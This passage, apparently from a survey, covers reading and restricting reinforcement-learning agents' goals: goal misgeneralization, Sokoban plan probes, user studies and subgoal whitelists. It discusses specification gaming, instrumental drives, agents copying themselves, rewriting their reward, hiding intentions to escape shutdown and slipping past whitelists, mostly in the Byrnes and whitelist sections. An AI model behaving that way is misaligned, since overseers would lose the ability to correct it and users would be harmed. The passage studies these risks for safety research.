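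Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate the benefit with a simulated honey badger that has to fetch a key, honey and flowers without dying of thirst or running into a fire. The best plan it found had a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of violating a constraint. An inspector who saw those figures would probably stop the badger, but if she were told only that the plan was the best available, she might not realise there was a problem.

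The objection is a good one against a single value function and also applies to feature attainment. The stopping value of 1.10 in the earlier example combined a state's ordinary value with a bonus, and the full GVF also adds the rewards along the way. But designers can give each event its own GVF. If the cumulant is always 0, there is no discounting, and the stopping value is 1 for trips that end in a collision and 0 for all others, the GVF is the probability of a collision. Lin and colleagues did something similar in Tug of War, where some features recorded how the game ended.

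Separate GVFs would still provide little information about timing, because an agent would need a great many of them to cover every possible moment. Ringstrom and Schrater allow one exception, when every action has only one possible outcome and every step carries the same penalty. Dividing the value of a shortest path by the penalty per step then gives exactly the number of steps to the goal. They also show how to reconstruct event probabilities for an agent trained on reward by simulating its policy forwards, although this takes extra work and an accurate model of the world.

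The full kernel is also much larger than a value function. In a world of 72 cells, a value function is a list of 72 numbers, while a kernel that covers every starting cell, every final cell and every duration up to 100 steps needs about half a million for the successes alone. An inspector could reduce this to about 5,000 by summing over durations, or look only at the overall chance of success. Ringstrom and Schrater have ways to break large kernels into smaller parts, but they acknowledge that the search for a good sequence of options can still grow exponentially. A kernel also records only how a trip ends. To find out how long the robot blocks the corridor on the way, the inspector would want a running total, which a GVF provides.

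More importantly, the kernel is readable because people defined the events. "Reaches the desk after 200 steps with probability 0.7" is clear to anyone who knows what the desk is. If an agent had invented the goal from a hidden unit, the entry would be "feature 2 exceeds 0.8 after 200 steps with probability 0.7", which would not help an inspector understand what the robot was going to do. Ringstrom and Schrater make their case with mathematics and simulated examples, so it remains to be tested how much better people understand an agent when they see events instead of values.

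OaK's option models could also obscure events. Sutton and colleagues use models that predict the average value of each feature when the option stops. If an option takes the robot ten metres east half the time and ten metres west the other half, a model with east-west position as a feature predicts that the robot will end up in the middle, where the option never stops. This doesn't harm planning as long as the agent's value estimates are a weighted sum of the features, but it would mislead an inspector who took the prediction for a destination. In the gridworld experiments, each cell had its own feature, so the averages kept the possible endings separate.

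## Goals that stay implicit in the policy

An agent with no manager, no options and no separate subtasks can still pursue a goal. The delivery robot might be a single network that turns camera images into movements, yet still find a new route to the right desk when somebody blocks the usual one. Its goal is then implicit, because no part of the agent is set aside to hold it. An inspector has to infer the goal from the robot's behaviour or search for it inside the network.

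### A maze network with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained a network of this kind to find a piece of cheese in simulated mazes. The layout changed every time, but the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied what this network does when the cheese is somewhere else. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, but in others it navigates competently to the top-right corner instead.

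Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend. Here the reward matched what the designers wanted, which was for the network to reach the cheese. But in the training mazes, a policy that headed for the corner would have earned about as much as one that headed for the cheese, so training did little to favor either.

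Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. They predicted the network's choice from three features: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the three features eliminated more than a third of the errors.

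The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. The network was apparently more likely to go to nearby cheese, even if a wall made the path long. So its choice of goal is partly predictable from the situation, but predictions based on all three features would still be wrong in more than one maze in six.

### Searching for the cheese inside the network

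About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly matches the layout of the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 whose activations were high wherever the cheese was.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the network does, so they copied the activations of the 11 channels from one maze into the network while it was solving another. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, the network's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both.

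The 11% suggests that these channels also carry some information about other things. The 40% may understate their influence, because a new cheese position often requires the same turn as the old one, and the network sometimes ignores the cheese.

The researchers also redirected the network by hand, setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They scored the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right action at each step towards the target. A three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would score 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. For a ten-step path with those scores, the chance of making no wrong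 move would rise from about 1.3% to 2.6%.

Moving the cheese itself redirected the network better than any edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find. They also found no circuits for the network's other goal, reaching the corner, which is the goal its designers would most want to know about.

Director's designers knew where its goal vector would be before they trained it. With the maze-solving network, six researchers had to search a trained network for part of a goal, and they already knew what to look for. The cheese also has a visible position on a map, so a goal such as "keep the corridor quiet" would be harder to spot in a grid of activations.

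### What training history reveals

An inspector can also learn about implicit goals from how the agent was trained. Suppose the cheese had been outside the corner in one training maze out of every 1,000. A policy that always went to the corner would lose at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, so a training method that maximises average reward could easily produce it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise worst-case regret instead of maximising average reward. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward that the policy gets. The corner policy has almost no regret on average but a great deal in the one odd maze, so a method that minimises worst-case regret would reject it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive near-optimal training on average reward but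 not on worst-case regret. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random environments, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. The approach presumably still needs some environments in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If the designers never thought of moving the cheese, neither method would have a maze in which the corner policy did badly.

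In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They then trained most of the agents on a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

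They then tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the agent should prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the training required the agents to be this consistent. Their consistency is a reasonable basis for saying that they have goals, even though the goals aren't listed anywhere in the agents.

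Agents also still valued features of their first object after a second stage of training that didn't reward those features. If both objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued red more strongly and learned to value the second object's shape less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. Someone who inspected only the latest stage would miss the influence of the earlier one.

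Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It represents the agent's values with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. They report that it predicts well, even for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to fit it. They deliberately chose a toy setting, and it remains to be seen whether such a simple model would work for an agent with a long and varied history.

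### Reading plans from Sokoban players

The most detailed work on implicit plans concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC, a type of network that plays the game well. It has no built-in world model or planning procedure, but it solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests that it has learned to plan.

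Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation inside one such network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read an agent's plan with *linear probes*, simple programs that learn to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square on the board, their probe predicts, for example, whether the agent will next push a box off that square up, down, left or right, or will never push one off it. For each of these five answers, the probe computes a weighted sum of the square's 32 activations, and it picks the answer with the highest total.

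When the probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first follow a route that looks promising but is blocked, then switch to a longer one. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were decoding information that the network had computed.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the plan controls the agent's behaviour. They designed levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations so that the network represented the long route as its plan. When they altered the plan for the agent's own route, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. When they altered the plan for a box's route, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size worked 4%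 to 34% of the time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they did not need probes. Many of the network's channels each represent a direction of movement, and a high activation on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in that direction. The paper identifies 59 of these *path channels* among the 96 channels examined. Wiping the stored contents of all 59 reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

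Editing the path channels for the agent's movement changed its next action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for an earlier probe. For box movement, the figures were 86% and 83%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still point an inspector to the wrong part of the network.

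In one respect, the evidence for this implicit plan is now better than the evidence for Director's explicit goals, because researchers have overwritten the plan and checked what the agent does. But the work took several teams, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. Bush and colleagues also had to decide in advance which facts to probe for. A probe for the direction of boxes can't detect that an agent is pursuing something unrelated to boxes, so the inspector again has to know what to look for.

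A plan also isn't the same as a goal. The arrows show where the boxes will go, but readers infer the reason from the rules of Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found a mismatch between what the network values and how it was trained. Its path channels don't represent plan length at all, even though the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. The network usually picks the shorter route because it builds plans outwards from the boxes and the targets, and the shorter route joins up first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

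They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The difference between its goal and its reward is harmless here, but it shows that an inspector can't determine an agent's goal just from the reward its designers wrote.

### Does seeing the plan help people?

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing explicit and implicit plans, using four Sokoban agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by simulating possible futures in a learned world model, DRC plans implicitly, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, first from the current situation alone and then with access to the agent's internal workings. A prediction counted as correct only if all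 five actions were right.

Access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of predictions about it from 40% to 87%. The improvement was similar for Thinker but only moderate for DRC and IMPALA. The researchers also had the network predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves. Access to the internal workings of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions, probably because the square had no effect on reward and the agents had no reason to represent it.

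This is good evidence that an explicit plan is easier to use, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret. MuZero's plan is a list of simulated moves that it tends to carry out, so the predictor could do well just by copying the first five. For DRC, the predictor had to learn from examples how to interpret the activations, and it might have done better with information about path channels. The predictor was also given plans rather than subgoals, and it was a neural network, for which it makes no difference whether a goal is written in English or as 1,024 numbers.

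Studies with people are fewer and less direct. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue one of four goals in the video game Ms. Pacman: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which goal it was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

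| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

For each of the four goals, people who saw the highlighted pictures most often chose a wrong answer. Participants were also frequently overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. So asking people whether a goal picture makes sense to them, as a designer might do with Director's, isn't enough to show that they understand it.

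None of these explanations showed a subgoal. An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), came a little closer by showing some participants the components of an agent's reward in a game. Only eight participants noticed a fault in how the agent had learned, and all of them had seen the reward components, so the result is encouraging but rests on few people.

There seems to be no published study in which people predict an agent's behaviour both with and without seeing its subgoals, though one may exist. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose asking people to predict an agent's next subgoal. They know of no objective way to determine the agent's true subgoal, and suggest that researchers may have to label it by hand. An agent that records its subgoals would partly solve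 this problem, if the record is faithful.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group the maze with Director's goal pictures, a second group only the maze, and a third group the maze with goal pictures from a different episode. They could then ask everyone where the robot will go next and how confident they are. If the third group were as confident as the first, the pictures would be making people feel informed without helping them predict the robot's movements.

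### The manager's own reasons

Suppose someone trained a manager and a worker on Langosco's mazes, and the manager recorded each subgoal as a pair of map coordinates. In training, those coordinates would always lie near the top right, whether the manager had learned to target the cheese or the corner. An inspector could therefore read thousands of subgoals before deployment without learning which one the manager was targeting.

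If the manager picked the corner after the cheese had moved, an inspector could see the mistake in the record before the worker took a step. With a single network, she would have to watch the agent walk past the cheese or know which channels to check.

An agent could do some of this checking itself. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that generate explicit targets and then evaluate them, and argues that the evaluator can reject targets that result from goal misgeneralization. Among other things, the evaluator judges whether the agent can reach a target, which would help with impossible targets. But the agent can reach the top-right corner, so an evaluator that checked only reachability would accept it as a target.

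The record also leaves out why the manager chose a subgoal. Director's pictures, for example, don't show whether the manager set a goal for the task reward or for its exploration bonus. The delivery robot's manager might choose "be in the east doorway" because the desk is beyond it, because the robot has rarely been there, or because the robot can wedge the fire door from that spot. The reasons are in the manager's policy and value function, which are ordinary networks with no recorded goals of their own, so the inspector faces the cheese problem again with the manager.

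She does have one advantage at that level, because the manager makes choices infrequently and she can name at least some of them. She could adapt Brown and Young's method by offering the manager pairs of subgoals and fitting a score to each. Ten subgoals would give only 45 pairs. If the manager preferred "east doorway with the fire door open" to "east doorway with the fire door shut", she could repeat the test in a building where an open fire door saves no time. If the preference disappeared, the manager probably valued the open door only for speed. If it remained, the manager might have come to value the open door for its own sake. Nobody appears to have tried this on a trained manager.

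### What a list of subgoals reveals about final aims

Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels, cure a disease or win an election will usually do better with more money, more energy and more time before anyone switches it off. Safety researchers call the tendency to pursue such things an *instrumental drive*, and worry that very capable agents will have it regardless of what their designers intended.

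These subgoals serve so many ends that they are weak evidence of which end the agent has. Suppose an inspector assigns a 1% probability to the delivery robot trying to collect as much power as it can. A power-collecting robot might choose the subgoal "recharge the battery" on 95% of days, and a robot trying only to deliver parcels might choose it on 90%. If the inspector sees this subgoal ten days in a row and treats the days as independent, Bayes' rule raises her probability from 1% to only about 1.7%.

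The details of a subgoal can be much more revealing. Suppose the robot decides to recharge when its battery is already 95% full. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels would do this on 1% of days, and one whose goal is to collect power would do it on 20%. A single such entry raises the probability that the robot's goal is to collect power from 1% to about 17%. An inspector should therefore want the record to include amounts and circumstances as well as the type of subgoal. She could also give the robot a full battery and a free charger and see whether it still sets subgoals to get more power.

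A harmless final goal can still lead to harmful subgoals. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a powerful agent for help learning Spanish over the next five years. The agent could make copies of itself to earn or steal as much money as possible, in case money turned out to be useful. It could then hire tutors, fund research into teaching methods, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam.

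"Earn money to hire a tutor" would look sensible on a list of subgoals. The danger lies in how much money the agent collects, how it gets the money, and what it does to anyone who gets in the way. An inspector who confirmed that the final goal was good Spanish would still have little reason to relax. In a case like this, the subgoals matter more than the final goal, so they are worth reading even if they never reveal it. The example is a thought experiment, and the systems whose subgoals researchers have examined, such as Director, are far too limited to show whether such a plan would appear among the recorded subgoals.

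### Silver and Sutton's plan for steering agents

Byrnes was responding to a proposal by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In a 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. They also sketch a way for users to steer such agents. It doesn't depend on reading the agent's goals, because it works by changing what the agent gets rewarded for:

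1. The world supplies measurable signals, such as exam results, costs or a person's heart rate.
2. A neural network turns some combination of these signals into a reward that suits the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to maximise this reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the reward network adjusts the combination.

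Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The agent optimises the signals at the lower level, and the system optimises the user's satisfaction at the upper level. They argue that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning. They present it as one possible approach.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning but thinks this plan would fail. His first objection is that agents can get a high reward in ways the user would hate, a problem he calls *specification gaming*. For instance, the agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, which at two shakes a second would record 172,800 steps a day. If the reward also depended on the user's reported satisfaction, the agent could force the user to report being happy.

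The second objection is goal misgeneralization. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with its learned value function, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. The value function and the reward can disagree about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge in advance that taking it would be bad, and so never receive the reward that would change their minds. Trying a bad plan would normally correct the agent's value function, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward.

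Developers currently deal with both problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off if they don't like it, and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to avoid correction, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

Silver had addressed part of this on a DeepMind podcast, where he said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was needed. But he suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice if it was causing distress and change course, well before it covered the world in paperclips. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could earn its reward by suppressing the signs. He also doubts that the upper level helps, because if every available combination of signals leads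 a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing cleverly among them makes no difference.

Byrnes supports the claim about "every combination" with examples, not a proof, and challenges others to write down a reward that he can't break. He is more persuasive about when feedback would fail. Silver's answer is good as long as the user can notice the paint shaker and mark the agent down, but not once the agent can control what the user notices or reports. So the two sides disagree less about today's agents than about whether feedback can shape an agent's motives before the agent can interfere with that feedback.

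Sutton, who answered Byrnes on X in April 2025, had argued differently in a talk. He pointed out that the AIs people fear don't exist yet, and asked whether the threat was in the machines or projected onto them by people. Byrnes objects that the preprint predicts future agents' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, and that their motives can be predicted the same way. That seems fair, although such reasoning is only as good as its assumptions about how the agents will learn.

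A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve much of the specification-gaming problem before they can build extremely capable agents, and that the tools they develop would also help with safety. The commenter made an exception for goals that form inside the agent, as in the maze network. Byrnes replied that ordinary debugging should fix the cheating seen in the language models of the time, but that he, Silver and Sutton were thinking of future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

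Byrnes believes a solution probably exists, partly because people learn from rewards too, and many of them are kind. He suspects the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. An artificial version would need some way to read the agent's plans while the agent is still forming them, as the Sokoban researchers can do for a game with boxes and walls. He has been trying to work out how this part of the brain's reward system operates, but says he doesn't have an answer yet.

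## Restricting which subgoals an agent may set

Designers can limit the subgoals an agent may set even when they can't be sure which goals it will develop. They can write a fixed list of subtasks, permit only part of the goal space, change where options may start and must stop, or build a safety constraint into how the agent discovers skills.

### A list written by people

In the oldest of these approaches, the programmer defines all the subgoals. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2008) describes a method from the late 1990s in which a programmer splits a task into subtasks and decides which subtasks may call which others. For each subtask, the programmer writes a *termination predicate*, which tests whether the subtask is finished, and a local reward, which ranks the states where it might finish. The agent learns only how to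 carry out the subtasks and when to call them.

The structure of the program restricts the manager to a fixed list of subgoals. A delivery robot's manager might choose among "fetch parcel", "go to doorway" and "hand over parcel". It could not choose "wedge the fire door open", and an inspector could read every subgoal because a person wrote it.

Dietterich acknowledges that a badly chosen hierarchy leads to a worse policy. Even a sensible hierarchy can make the policy worse, because MAXQ optimises each subtask separately. Suppose the mailroom has two exits, and the local reward for "leave the mailroom" is the same for both. The robot will learn to use the nearer exit, even if the other is five steps further away but saves thirty steps later. The programmer can prevent this with a better local reward, but only if they anticipate the problem.

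After training, a MAXQ agent can also use its learned values to choose again at every step instead of letting each subtask run to its end. Dietterich found that this often improves performance. But the resulting policy no longer has to follow the programmer's decomposition, so someone who approved the hierarchy hasn't approved the agent's new behavior.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, tried expert-chosen subgoals in two training exercises from the strategy game. One was to collect minerals and gas. In the other, Build Marines, the player has to gather minerals, build supply depots, build barracks and then train marines. The researchers made a smaller game for each of the later steps and moved the agent on when its average reward passed a threshold or it had used up its share of the training.

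| Player | Training samples per exercise | Build Marines, average score | Minerals and gas, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with expert subgoals | 3.4 million and 10 million | 6.7 | 478.5 |
| Agent without subgoals, 2017 | 600 million | 3 | 3,978 |
| Agent without subgoals, 2019 | 10 billion | 123 | 5,055 |
| Human expert | – | 133 | 7,566 |

The low scores don't show that the list held the agent back, because the agent had far less training than the others. The list also applied only during training. In the last stage, the agent played the whole exercise for the exercise's own reward and didn't have to follow the experts' steps. The subgoals did help diagnose poor performance. The best of five Build Marines agents averaged 6.7 and the worst 0.1, and their progress on each subgoal showed that the worst one had hardly learned to build barracks.

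### A permitted region of goal space

An agent that uses coordinates as goals has too many possible goals to list, so its designers could instead permit a region, such as every point on the ground floor that is at least two metres from a fire door. A few lines of code between the manager and the worker could enforce this by rejecting a forbidden goal and having the manager choose another, or by replacing it with the nearest permitted point. Replacement can fail because the nearest permitted point might be on the other side of a wall.

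No published study seems to draw such a boundary around an agent's subgoals and measure what it prevents, though one may exist. The boundary could fail if the manager uses goals as steering signals, because it could get the robot to the fire door by setting a permitted goal beyond it. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) treats a goal as an identifier the manager uses to trigger a behaviour, rather than as a state to reach. On that view, the boundary restricts the identifiers, and designers still have to find out which behaviours each one triggers.

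### Options that stop when a manoeuvre becomes unsafe

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) restrict options by changing their initiation and termination sets. Their virtual driver controls one car on a simulated three-lane motorway. It has six hand-designed options: speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, change lane to the right, carry on as before, and brake in an emergency.

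Before an option starts, and at every step while it runs, the system tests whether the manoeuvre is safe. The test uses a braking rule:

min(d, d + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > d_safe

Here d is the gap between two cars, v_L is the speed of the front car, v_F is the speed of the rear car, b is each car's maximum deceleration, and d_safe is the smallest acceptable gap. The longer expression is the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a halt. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the rear car at 30, both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and d_safe is 5 metres. A current gap of 60 metres passes because it would leave 60 + 40 − 90 = 10 metres, but a gap of 50 metres fails because it would leave zero.

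When a manoeuvre fails the test in some state, the system removes that state from the option's initiation set and adds it to the termination set. The option can't start there, and if it is already running, it stops. Nobody has to list the unsafe states in advance, because the system tests each one as it comes up. The test relies on a crude prediction in which the car reaches its target position and speed instantly and all the other traffic stays where it was.

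Stopping an option can leave the car in an unsafe position, such as across two lanes when a lane change stops halfway. The emergency option may therefore start in any state, so that it can take over. It runs one step at a time, slowing the car and moving it towards the nearest safe region. A delivery robot would need a similar option for when its restrictions rule out all others.

De Cooman and Suykens trained ten drivers for each of four designs, and none of them crashed during training or evaluation. One of the designs had no options and instead set the car's speed and position directly, within limits derived from the same braking rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the braking rule in this simulator, but it doesn't show that editing options is safer than limiting actions.

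The options made the driving more consistent. Lane changes took about five seconds almost every time, while the driver without options often changed lanes too abruptly. A driver that could run only one option at a time learned slowly. The most successful driver used options only for lane changes and chose its own speed within the safe limits.

These edits would make an option harder to inspect in one way, because its termination set would mix states the option is meant to reach with states it is meant to avoid. An inspector would need a separate list of each. Applying the same method to discovered options would also take more work, because a lane change has a target position that the system can test, but for a discovered option the system would have to rely on the agent's own prediction of where the option leads.

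### A safety constraint on skill discovery

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) let a real four-legged robot discover its own skills under a safety constraint. Their system, URSA, describes a skill by the average of its features over time. If the features record which feet are on the ground, (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) is a gait that keeps each left foot on the ground 80% of the time and each right foot 30%, perhaps a limp. If the designers don't supply any features, a network learns to compress data such as joint angles and body height into a short code (two numbers in the main experiment).

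The policy takes the skill, z, as an input, so z is a goal vector. For each skill, URSA solves this problem:

maximise V(s, z), subject to ‖average features − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0

V is the expected reward, which mostly comes from moving forward. The condition with δ keeps the robot's behaviour close to the skill it was given. C is the expected total of a cost that is above zero only when the robot leaves a set of safe states. The researchers defined this set by hand to keep the robot upright.

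URSA applies the constraint in two places:

1. **During training**, it gives the cost a weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is 1, the policy ignores both the reward and the skill and learns only to reduce the cost. As the robot becomes safer, the weight falls and the other aims count again.
2. **When it stores skills**, it accepts only features that the robot produced in a safe state. It keeps 4,096 of them and discards the most redundant one each time it adds another, so the collection spreads out. The robot then draws new skills to practise from around the stored ones.

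The stored collection of skills is the closest thing in these experiments to a permitted region of goal space. But URSA adds some random variation when it draws a skill, so the result can fall slightly outside the region the stored skills cover.

The constraint on C can also leave a loophole, depending on how designers set the cost. Suppose each safe step costs −0.1 and each step of a fall costs 1. A gait with one falling step in every 20 would have a total cost of −0.9 per cycle, ignoring discounting, so it would satisfy the constraint. Designers can close this loophole by setting the cost of every safe state to zero.

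The real robot learned from five hours of experience. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as much of the range of joint angles as those of two comparison methods. The researchers also disabled joints or whole legs and had the robot search its collection of skills for a gait that still worked. URSA outperformed the comparison methods in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though the real results come from only two runs.

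So the robot could still discover a wide range of skills under a safety constraint. It is less clear whether the constraint prevented many falls, because the researchers set out to test the skills' diversity, reuse and control. A person also had to bring the robot back when it walked out of the training area. The constraint allowed it to leave as long as it stayed upright, because the safe set covered posture but not location.

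Grillotti and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn the boundaries of safety from data. But *Learning to be Safe* (2020) points out that an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe. It therefore lets the agent fail where failure does little harm, such as in a simulation or while a robot moves slowly, and then uses what the agent learned to constrain later training. *SLIM* (2024) combines several learned judgements of a skill, while *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) shapes skills with human feedback.

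### Getting round a whitelist

Suppose the delivery robot's designers give it a whitelist of ten subgoals that doesn't include wedging the fire door open. How much the whitelist prevents depends on whether the manager may also choose *primitive actions*, the robot's individual small movements.

Letting the manager choose primitive actions as well as options can help it reach goals that options alone cannot. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a building where every option leads to a doorway and the task is to reach the middle of a room. No sequence of options will get the agent there, but with primitive actions it can travel from doorway to doorway and then walk the last few steps. The manager in the paper's own system, MODAC, can choose either.

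But a manager that can walk to the middle of a room one step at a time can wedge the fire door the same way, so the whitelist makes wedging the door harder to learn but not impossible. If it takes 12 particular movements in a row, and the robot has five to choose from at each step, random movement would succeed about once in 244 million attempts. The robot would learn much sooner if opening the door partway already saved it some time.

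MODAC discourages primitive actions during training by penalizing the manager each time it has to choose again. In a gridworld with four rooms, the manager chose options more often than primitive actions throughout training. An inspector could monitor this ratio and look closely at any long run of primitive actions near a fire door. That run would have no recorded subgoal, so she would have to infer its purpose from the robot's behaviour.

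If the designers ban primitive actions, the manager can no longer steer the robot step by step to an unlisted state, but the robot also can't reach the middle of a room. A primitive action is an option that can start anywhere and lasts one step, so designers could compromise by shrinking its initiation set. The robot could then take single steps in the offices but not in the corridor with the fire door.

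Even a strict whitelist limits only the manager, so the worker can still wedge the door on its way to a permitted doorway. The two hallway options similarly stopped in the same place but took different routes. Testing every step, as the driving system does, guards against this better, provided the designers can write a test for the harm they want to avoid.

### Combining permitted subgoals

Subgoals that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Suppose the whitelist includes "take hold of the trolley", "be in the north passage" and "let go of the trolley". If the robot pursues them in that order, it may leave the trolley holding the fire door open. Someone who reviewed each subgoal separately, or even every pair, could miss this.

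With ten subgoals, there are one million possible six-step plans. Reviewing one a minute without a break would take almost two years. Subgoals are useful largely because an agent can recombine their solutions, which Klissarov and colleagues call compositionality, so designers can't remove this ability without losing much of the benefit.

Designers could reduce the work by checking situations instead of plans. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe everything relevant, such as whether the robot is holding the trolley and whether the fire door is open. These facts allow 1,024 possible situations. If each of ten subgoals has one predictable outcome in each situation, a computer can check whether any plan, however long, leaves the door open by considering only 10,240 outcomes. The effect sets and masks that Konidaris and colleagues studied could supply these outcomes. But the predictions would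 have to be accurate, and the designers would have to think to include the fire door among the ten facts.

### Whitelisting codes that nobody can read

People can understand a whitelist only as well as they understand the goals on it. Director's manager chooses from about 16.8 million codes. If a person looked at the decoded pictures and approved 1,000 of them, the whitelist would cover roughly 0.006% of the codes. Approving whole groups of similar codes would be faster, but changing one of a code's eight symbols might change the decoded picture from a shut door to an open one. A code's meaning can also change as the agent learns.

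URSA avoids much of this problem because it tests the robot's state, not its learned code. The researchers didn't need to know what the two numbers meant to check whether the robot was upright. Where designers can describe a hazard in terms of states, testing states seems better than trying to work out which codes are dangerous.

### What a restriction costs

Nachum and colleagues provide a mathematical bound on how much reward an agent loses by having to act through goals. They were interested in how to encode goals, so applying the bound to a whitelist is an extension of their work. They compare the best policy that works through the available goals with the best policy that can choose any behaviour at all:

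loss ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γⁿ))

This is a simplified form of their expression. R is the largest possible reward per step, positive or negative, γ is the discount factor, and n is the number of steps between the manager's choices. The error, ε, measures how poorly the goals cover the possible behaviours. It is small only if, for every n-step behaviour in every state, some goal makes the worker visit nearly the same states with nearly the same probabilities. It is 0 if the match is always perfect and 1 if some behaviour has no overlap with anything the goals can produce.

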